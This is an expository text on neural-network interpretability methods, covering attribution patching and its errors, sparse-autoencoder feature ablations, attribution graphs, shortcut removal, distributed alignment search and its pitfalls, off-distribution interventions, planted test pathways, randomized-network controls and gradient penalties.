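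In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave the language model Gemma-2-9B the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They then removed one learned feature at one layer, at every position except the first, and let the later layers run as usual. The probability rose to 0.403, so the feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Removing a different feature altered the model's activity four times as much but barely changed the probability. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how common such cases are.

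### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Patching every component of a large model takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a is the component's activity in the original run and a′ is the value to be patched in, then

estimated effect = ∂m/∂a × (a′ − a)

For a component with several numbers, the method adds up the products. It needs one run on each input and one backward pass. Apart from the sign, the formula is gradient times input, applied to an internal unit, with a′ as the baseline. The attribution score therefore estimates what the intervention measures, and it is accurate when the change is small.

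Integrated Gradients makes the relation exact for a group of units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that if the patched values are the group's baseline, completeness makes the scores add up to the effect of patching the whole group. They add that this would be an inefficient way to find the effect, since one patched run gives it directly. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that a single unit's score matches the effect of patching that unit alone. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), Integrated Gradients gave x₂ no credit, but patching x₂ alone to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

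The first-order formula fails in three situations.

One is saturation. Where the output has levelled off, as in the earlier example of min(1, 5t), the slope is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0. *AtP* (2024) identifies this problem in attention heads. When a head already gives nearly all its weight to one word, small changes hardly matter, but a large change can redirect the head to another word. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them.

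Cancellation can also make the estimate wrong. Suppose a unit with activation a affects the output by two routes, and the output is 5a − min(1, 5a). At a = 0, the slopes of the two routes are 5 and −5, so the estimated effect of any change is 0. But setting a to 1 changes the output by 5 − 1 = 4. *AtP* proposes randomly dropping parts of the backward pass so that the two routes do not always cancel.

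The formula also fails for large changes, because the slope itself changes along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error for a change of size δ as

error = ½ × curvature × δ² + a smaller remainder

The curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. If it stays constant, doubling the change to a unit makes the estimate's error four times as large. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature depends mainly on the rest of the network. The curvature from a unit to the output was between 2 and 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Someone who examines only the unit therefore cannot tell whether the estimate is reliable.

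One proposed correction adds the curvature term to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass. For large changes, the method splits the path into several steps and corrects each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Corrections in five steps |
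|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |

For Pythia-410M on the names, the change was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. No correction helped much for facts, where even Integrated Gradients with ten steps left an error of 63.91% on Pythia-410M. This is puzzling, since Integrated Gradients applied to one component at a time should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or curvature isn't the main problem for these tasks.

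Such errors can change which components a researcher studies next. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on choosing the name, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang also suggest dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate and checking only the components where this ratio is high. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. This caught 89% of the components with an error above half the true effect, but most of the flagged components were false alarms.

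### Activity that predicts an answer without affecting it

Researchers often look for important learned features by correlation. They run many ordinary inputs through a model and check which features are active when it behaves in a certain way. Guo and colleagues tested whether such evidence predicts what happens when someone intervenes, using four language models and tasks such as naming a country's capital or doing simple arithmetic.

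Researchers ablated one learned feature at a time and compared the effect on the answer's log probability with two predictions. One was the gradient-based estimate from attribution patching. The other came from a probe, a linear regression of the log probability on the feature's activity at the last word of the prompt. Among ablations that had any effect, attribution patching predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in only 17% to 35%.

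The probe did worse than a coin toss because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss. The probe uses only the last word, so it predicts zero whenever the learned feature is inactive there, even if it is active earlier in the prompt. They also compared the probe's prediction with the gradient's for pairs of a learned feature and a task. Both predictions were clearly different from zero in 331 pairs, and they had the same sign in 217 of these. Probes that averaged over all the words rarely predicted zero, but their sign still differed from the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases. The scoring rule therefore explains only part of the probe's failure.

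Suppose two internal units always have the same value, and the output equals the second and doesn't depend on the first. A probe on the first unit finds a perfect association with the output and predicts that raising the unit by 1 will raise the output by 1. But the gradient for that unit is 0, and changing it does nothing. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activity in a direction in which it never varies on ordinary inputs, no statistic computed from ordinary activity and outputs can determine the edit's effect without further assumptions about the network. The distinction between association and reliance therefore applies inside the network too, as it did for gender in the networks trained on celebrity photographs.

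The gradient's success also has limits. Guo and colleagues also tested adding learned features to the activity instead of removing them. When they added as much as the highest observed activity, the gradient still predicted the sign for nearly all the features. At five times that amount, its prediction was off by more than half its size for 65% to 74% of the features that a standard importance test had selected.

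*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) contains a result that seems to contradict this success. The experimenters added a direction that stands for a concept, such as "bread", to the activity of the language model Gemma3-27B. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It sometimes said yes, and never did so when they had injected nothing. To find out what produced the answer, they gave each learned feature a score for its direct contribution:

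direct attribution = (match between the learned feature's direction and the direction that favours "Yes" over "No") × activity

The 200 learned features with the highest scores were reset to their values in a run without an injection, which had no measurable effect on how often the model reported a detection. Resetting the 200 that most strongly favoured "No" in the same way reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. These features are normally active and produce a default "No". The injection suppresses them, and resetting them restores the "No".

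The conflict with Guo and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two scores measure different things. Direct attribution counts only a learned feature's direct effect on the output, whereas the full gradient also counts its effects through later layers. Direct attribution also multiplies by the feature's whole activity, while the intervention changed only the part due to the injection. A feature that was equally active with and without an injection could therefore get a high score even though resetting it would change nothing. The intervention's outcome measure was also coarser, since a small shift in the probability of "Yes" might not change many replies.

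The same experiments show that an effect can be spread across too many features to find by testing them one at a time. Other learned features in earlier layers suppress the "No" features. Resetting the highest-ranked of these had only a modest effect on detection, and the detection rate fell from 38.6% to 13.8% only when the researchers reset all 441,000 they had identified. If a network represented a shortcut in this way, someone who ablated its learned features one at a time might wrongly conclude that the network did not rely on the shortcut.

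Larger components can be easier to test. When the experimenters replaced the output of one part of layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. That part was also the only component whose activity clearly raised detection when they patched it into a run without an injection. The first test corresponds to erasing a tag from a horse picture, and the second to pasting the tag next to a car.

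### Attribution graphs as hypotheses

A list of important learned features doesn't show how they work together. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues published a method called circuit tracing, which draws an attribution graph for a language model's answer. The nodes are learned features, and each arrow is labeled with an estimate of how much one node affects another or the output. An arrow is a hypothesis that intervening on the first node should change the second by about the estimated amount.

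*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a graph of this kind for the injected concepts. It scores each learned feature by multiplying two slopes, one for how fast the feature's activity changes with the strength of the injection and one for how fast the output changes with that activity. A feature therefore scores high only if it both responds to the injection and affects the answer. In the graph for "bread", some food-related features and some general ones feed into a middle group, which leads to a single "No" feature in layer 45.

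The arrows from the middle group imply that it suppresses the "No" feature. For six concepts, the researchers ablated the whole group while the injection was in place, and the "No" feature's activity roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Ablating learned features with weak attribution scores left the feature's activity close to its original level, which shows that the rise was not just a reaction to any disturbance. However, the researchers drew the graph to check a circuit they had already worked out from ablations, so it was not a blind prediction.

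It is also possible to test a whole graph at once. Marks and colleagues keep the nodes in the graph as they are, replace everything else with its average, and compute

faithfulness = (m with only the graph − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every node is set to its average value. If m is 6 for the full model, 4 for the graph alone and 1 for "nothing", the faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 3/5. Fewer than 100 learned features explained most of Pythia-70M's performance at choosing between singular and plural verbs, whereas it took about 1,500 single units to explain half.

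A graph that people can read may still leave out most of what the model does. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node until 86 were left, so that they could label each by hand. The resulting graph gave an intelligible account of how the model carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural past the intervening clause, but its faithfulness was 0.21.

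### Removing shortcuts from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used learned features to remove a shortcut, with a method they call SHIFT:

1. Estimate which learned features affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person look at each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate those judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

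Researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that used biographies to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The method identified 67 learned features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

The table shows results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

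| Classifier | Answers that match the profession (%) | Answers that match the gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 learned features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 single units ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier's answers followed gender much more closely than profession. Ablating the 55 learned features removed nearly all of this dependence on gender, which is good evidence that the dependence ran through those features. Further training on the same one-sided data did not bring the shortcut back.

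Single units worked much less well. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of them, so they gave up on having a person choose. For the units row in the table, they instead chose units by their effect on gender predictions, using labels from the balanced set. When they chose 55 learned features the same way, overall accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with human judgement, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%. The human choices were therefore at least as good as choices based on labels that a developer would often lack.

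"Sparse Feature Circuits" describes SHIFT as able to remove a shortcut that nobody knew about beforehand. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because the people who judged the learned features had designed the task around gender. A stronger test would use judges who knew only that the task was to recognise professions. Ablating a random 55 of the 67 features would also help show how much of the improvement depends on the judgements.

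*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. Freight cars in ImageNet photographs are often covered in graffiti, and classifiers can come to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car. Starting from a single photograph, the researchers used attribution patching to find the three most important learned features in each layer and the connections between them. A freight car feature near the output had three main inputs, which responded to graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers then ablated the graffiti feature.

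They did this for seven classes with known shortcuts, using one photograph for each. They measured how well the class score separated photographs of the real object from photographs that showed only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a freight car. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures hardly changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. An existing method that analyses all the training pictures of a class reached an AUROC of 0.917. A learned feature found in one photograph therefore accounted for much of the network's reliance on the shortcut in others.

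Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so for this method the researchers removed and rescaled parts of the backward pass. Changes to the backward pass had made Guided Backpropagation nearly insensitive to the class it was explaining, so there was reason to doubt the altered gradients. The researchers tested them by intervention, keeping only the learned features that the method had selected and measuring how much of the network's behaviour remained. Averaged over graphs of different sizes, faithfulness was 94.1% with the altered gradients, compared with 74.2% for plain gradients and 30.2% for learned features chosen at random.

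As with SHIFT, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for in each class, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone would overlook an unfamiliar shortcut or wrongly suspect a harmless learned feature. The name "graffiti" is a human judgement based on the pictures that activate the feature most. If the feature also responded to rust or painted metal, ablating it would remove those cues too, and the AUROC might rise just as much.

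## Checks on internal interventions

Some attribution methods produce convincing maps even for networks with random weights. Internal interventions need a similar check, because an edit to a network's activity can produce the expected answer even if the network lacks the mechanism the experimenter claims to have found.

The strength of the evidence from an intervention depends largely on how the experimenter chose the edit. In a plain edit, the experimenter decides beforehand what to change, for example copying the activity of one unit or one whole layer from another run. In an optimised search, the experimenter uses training to adjust the edit until the output changes in the intended way. Most of the risk of a misleading result comes from optimised searches, because training keeps any edit that works, whatever the reason.

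A widely used search is distributed alignment search (DAS). It looks for a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of units, that carries a particular piece of information. If h is the layer's state in the current run, h′ its state in another run and v a direction of length 1, then patching along v gives

patched state = h + ((h′ − h) · v) × v

The patch moves h along v until it matches h′ in that direction, without changing anything at right angles to v. DAS starts from a random direction and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the patch changes the network's answers as the experimenter's hypothesis predicts.

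### A working direction made of two idle units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a direction can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. It takes a number x and returns the same number:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit normally affects the output. The first unit is disconnected, which means it copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, which means it is always 0, but the output would change if it were not. The table shows what happens when an experimenter runs the model on input 1 and patches in activity from a run on input 5.

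| Patched part | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either idle unit alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their sum works as well as patching the unit that carries the number. The combined patch succeeds because the disconnected unit's value differs between the two runs and the dormant unit affects the output. The patch creates the state (3, 2, 1), which no input produces.

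Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to somebody. The right answer is the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on that part anyway, and also on the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads and adds to) at a point where the information does pass through.

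They measured how far each patch reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. A fall of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer gives the right name better odds than the wrong one.

| Patched part | Fall in log odds (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward part of layer 8 | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction found there by DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected component | 13.5 | 0.2 |
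| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction found there by DAS | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected component | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer made the model slightly more confident of the right name. Patching one direction within the layer removed almost half of the log odds, but most of that effect vanished without the direction's disconnected component, the part that has no effect on later computation. Such components are easy to find there because the layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, which leaves at least three quarters of the dimensions disconnected. Removing the disconnected component of a direction in the residual stream made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as genuine.

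### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks spread information over many units, and that a good method should find them.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test in the table rejects genuine findings. In the three-unit network, the direction of h₃ overlaps with one that doesn't affect the output, since raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this disconnected component from the direction of h₃, only 20% of the effect remained, and the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

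This figure depends on the length of the direction used for patching. Removing a component shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues patched along the shortened version. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code restores its length to 1 and say that this would make the loss even larger. In fact, it restores the full effect, and the output is 5 again. The test still cannot distinguish the genuine unit from the misleading direction in this network at either length. At length 1, both keep their full effect. At the shortened length, the misleading direction keeps 40%, more than the genuine unit.

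This is because the output depends on a single combination of the hidden units, so every direction has the same remainder once its disconnected component is removed. In GPT-2, the next step depends on up to 768 combinations, so different directions can leave different remainders for the test to compare. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the units in their small network artificial, because rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction take the role of h₃.

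The two groups also disagree about the 4.2% of answers that switched. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues take 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of worry by pointing out that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the signal, so one part that shifts the log odds by half is important even if it rarely switches the answer alone.

The most informative figure is the −8% from patching the whole layer. The layer may contain two real contributions that cancel out, one of which DAS found. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they expect to find such directions in every feed-forward layer between two parts that exchange a feature. Whether they are right may not matter to someone investigating a shortcut, because the contributions change together in normal use and the whole-layer patch measures their combined effect.

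### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine had a larger effect when patched alone than the entire residual stream did, which is odd because the stream contains that direction. Patching the direction lowered the log odds by 140.7%, while patching the stream lowered them by 123.6%. Such results are common. In CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole state.

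Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain where the excess comes from. Let Δ be the difference between the states in the two runs, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes,

effect of patching along v = (w · v) × (v · Δ)

If v takes each direction in an orthogonal basis in turn, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

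For example, suppose the state has two coordinates, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching only the first coordinate. Patching the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. The extra 0.207 comes from moving the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, by the same construction as the pair of idle units.

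If the output depends on the state in the same direction for every input, the largest possible excess depends only on the angle θ between that direction and the average change in the state:

largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

In the three-unit network, θ is about 72° and the ratio is 2.08. A search for the largest effect would therefore find a direction that gives an output of about 9.3, rather than the one that gives 5, even though neither input was above 5.

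DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions with exaggerated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. On film reviews, patching DAS directions in six small models had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect. In fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when the researchers changed only the loss, so that it penalised any departure from the whole-input effect.

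Deeper in the networks, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most sites, including some where the whole-state patch had no significant effect. A researcher who used DAS to find where a model represents a shortcut could therefore wrongly identify layers that don't pass it on. Patching the whole state at the same site is an easy way to notice this problem because it needs no training.

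### Maps flexible enough to match anything

DAS can also test a whole algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks a network computes whether x₁ = x₂, computes whether x₃ = x₄, and then checks whether the two results agree. An alignment map translates the network's internal state into these intermediate results. The researcher swaps one result between two runs and checks whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where it does.

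In standard DAS, the map is linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that a map with perfect accuracy then exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets these conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
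- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if the input can be recovered from a state, an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm's output after the swap and select a state that leads to that output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

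The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map, so the researchers tried to train some. On the equality task, where the answer is yes or no, flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy for small networks with random weights. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the maps reached 100% with randomly initialised language models from the Pythia family. The theorem assumes that a network can do the task, but these networks could not do it at all, so the result goes further than the theorem.

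Flexible maps also erased differences between layers that linear maps had shown. With linear maps, accuracy on the equality task fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate results were no longer available there in a simple form. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

Accuracy with linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely. As a 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the name task, accuracy with linear maps rose along with its performance, while accuracy with the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Using only linear maps is therefore a sensible precaution, but it assumes that the network stores the information linearly, and some networks seem not to. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be.

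The learned map did badly on test sentences that used different names from the training sentences. A researcher who reports a high score should therefore show that it holds for inputs unlike those used to find the map.

### States that the network never reaches

Plain edits can also produce off-distribution states. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

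Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that interventions commonly produce states that differ from natural ones. They found measurable differences with DAS, with states rebuilt by sparse autoencoders, and with mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes to a state. The feature ablations of Marks and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they keep what the autoencoder fails to capture.

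Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It is a problem if it switches on a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues give an example with a state (a, b, c, d) and three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is above 0 and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

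| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit changes both answers to "A", as intended, but in one case it works through u₃, which is inactive for every natural state. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would count both changes as evidence about how the network recognises class A.

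Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if the edited state is first moved to the nearest mixture of natural A states. This test is less clear than it seems, because the correction also cancels the edit that worked through u₁, a unit that class A normally uses. For both edited states, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0.

An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 before the network answers "C". After the edit, a signal of 0.75 is enough, but an experimenter who tested only weaker signals would not notice the change.

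As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps edited states close to natural states with the same intermediate results. A small penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and they had no method for telling them apart.

### Hidden pathways planted in language models

Liu and Chen addressed that gap in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) by planting the fault themselves, as other researchers had done for attribution maps. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran 1,405,500 interventions. In one task the model chose between "is" and "are", and in the other between "he" and "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that".

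Each planted unit computes

activity = ReLU(u · s − b)

where s is the input to a later layer and u is a direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value that u · s reached on any of their prompts, so the unit was silent on all of them and the model's answers stayed the same. An intervention that pushes s beyond that value switches the unit on. To find out whether a successful intervention depended on the planted units, they switched the units off and checked whether the answer changed back.

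They planted four kinds of pathway. One consisted of new units, and the others worked through 1, 64 or 128 existing units. In the 128-unit pathway, they kept each unit within its natural range, so that only the combination was unusual.

An obvious way to detect the problem is to measure how far the edited state lies from natural ones. Another is to look at what happens later in the network. Liu and Chen did this by holding each later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The table gives each method's AUROC for picking out the successes that depended on a planted pathway, where 0.5 is guessing. The ranges cover all four models.

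| Method | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural states (two measures), all pathways | 0.21–0.46 | 0.20–0.62 |
| Holding later units in range, the three more visible pathways | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Holding later units in range, the in-range pathway | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |

On the gender task, the distance measures did worse than guessing for every model. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway produced states closer to the natural ones than edits that succeeded through the model's own mechanism, perhaps because a smaller edit was enough to change the answer through the planted pathway. Two other measures of the edited state gave mixed results. An experimenter therefore cannot trust an edit just because the edited state looks normal.

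The method looks for individual units that are out of range, and the more visible pathways push units out of range, so the good results for these pathways partly follow from the method's design. The in-range pathway is the harder test. First moving the later layers' activity towards nearby natural states raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 for the Pythia models, but Qwen2.5-7B still scored 0.48 on the gender task.

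The experiment also shows how often an optimised search relies on a hidden pathway when one is available. For the three more visible kinds of planted pathway, the next table gives the share of DAS successes in which the pathway supplied more than half of the preference for the answer.

| Model | "He" or "she" (%) | "Is" or "are" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 |
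| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 |

DAS mostly used the pathways for gender but often did not use them for "is" and "are", where Liu and Chen say the model's own signal is strong. It seems to use whichever route is easier. Far fewer of the successes on the gender task used the in-range pathway, between 6% and 25%.

Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. On the gender task with the more visible pathways, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through those pathways. Even directions that DAS had found before the pathways existed could activate them when the researchers patched at up to four times the normal strength.

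On GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes on the gender task that ran mainly through a pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and lowered the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS could not use the genuine directions, the penalty reduced the number of false successes on this task, but at least 92% of the remaining ones still used a pathway.

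The results above come from models that Liu and Chen had altered. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended heavily on later units outside their natural range. For plain patches of a whole state, the figure was 0 in all four models. When DAS was barred from a single main direction in Pythia-6.9B, 2,232 interventions succeeded, and none depended heavily on such units.

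Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When DAS could not use one main direction, 49 of its 154 successes on "is" and "are" and 10 of its 71 on gender depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unaltered model and later layers may compensate when activity is restricted.

In the altered models, the check that gave the reassuring results caught 80% to 94% of the false successes that used the more visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used the in-range one. If trained models naturally contain pathways like the in-range one, the check would miss nearly all the false successes that use them. Individual figures can also be unstable. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the number of false successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853.

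### Comparing every result with a randomized network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general safeguard. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested very many places without correcting for the number of tests.

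The paper suggests running the complete analysis again on randomized versions of the network, much as randomization checks do for attribution maps. Let T be the score that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the interchange intervention accuracy, and let B be the number of randomized networks. Then

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If an explanation scores 95% on the trained network and none of 20 randomized networks reaches 95%, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three of the 20 do, it is 4/21, or about 0.19. Twenty is the smallest number of randomized networks that can give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The flexible alignment maps that reached 100% on random language models would get a p-value of 1, whatever their score on the trained model.

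The paper tried the test on probes, which predict a property from a network's activity without changing anything. At every layer, probes on BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. This doesn't mean that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word.

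Randomizing all the weights shows what the method finds in a network that has learned nothing. Resetting only one block, or using a partly trained version of the network, gives a stricter comparison because much of what the network has learned remains.

When an intervention uses a direction found by optimization, the experimenter has to repeat the search on every randomized network. Reusing the trained network's direction would make the test too easy to pass, because that direction was never fitted to the randomized networks. A plain patch involves no fitting, so the experimenter only has to rerun it on each network.

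A low p-value shows that the trained network differs from random ones in a way that affects the score, but not that the edit works through the mechanism the network normally uses. For example, DAS could score far higher on one of Liu and Chen's altered models than on any randomized copy even if most of its successes came through a planted pathway.

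## Correcting a model through its maps

Another way to test an attribution map is to use it to correct the model. If a map correctly shows that a classifier relies on a hospital tag, developers should be able to use the map to stop that reliance. They can then check the result without a map by testing the classifier on pictures where the tag is missing or points to the wrong answer.

Ordinary test accuracy cannot show whether the repair worked. Delzer and Bender trained a network to find cancer in microscope images from two hospitals. The colour cast from each hospital nearly always went with the same diagnosis. The network correctly classified 99.0% of held-back images from this collection, but 55.3% of a set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis, and 9.2% in its worst group. A successful repair may even lower ordinary test accuracy, because it removes a cue that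 helped on that test.

### A penalty on the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reasoned that if explanations describe a model faithfully, forcing the explanations to change should also change the model's behaviour. They marked the parts of each training input that should not matter and trained the network to minimise

loss = −Σₙ log(probability of the correct class) + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ (weight)²

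The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, and the last keeps the weights small. In the middle term, Aₙᵢ is 1 if part i of example n is marked irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k. This term grows when the gradient is large in a marked region. Ross and colleagues did not require large gradients in the relevant regions, because a network may rightly have small gradients everywhere when its prediction is confident.

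One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square was 255 − 25 × digit, so every 3 had a square of shade 180. In the test pictures, the shade was random. Without the penalty, the network got 55% of the test pictures right, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on ordinary digits. With the penalty on the squares, accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

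In another test, they added four measurements of flowers to a set of cancer data. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered the accuracy of networks trained without the penalty from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to networks trained with it.

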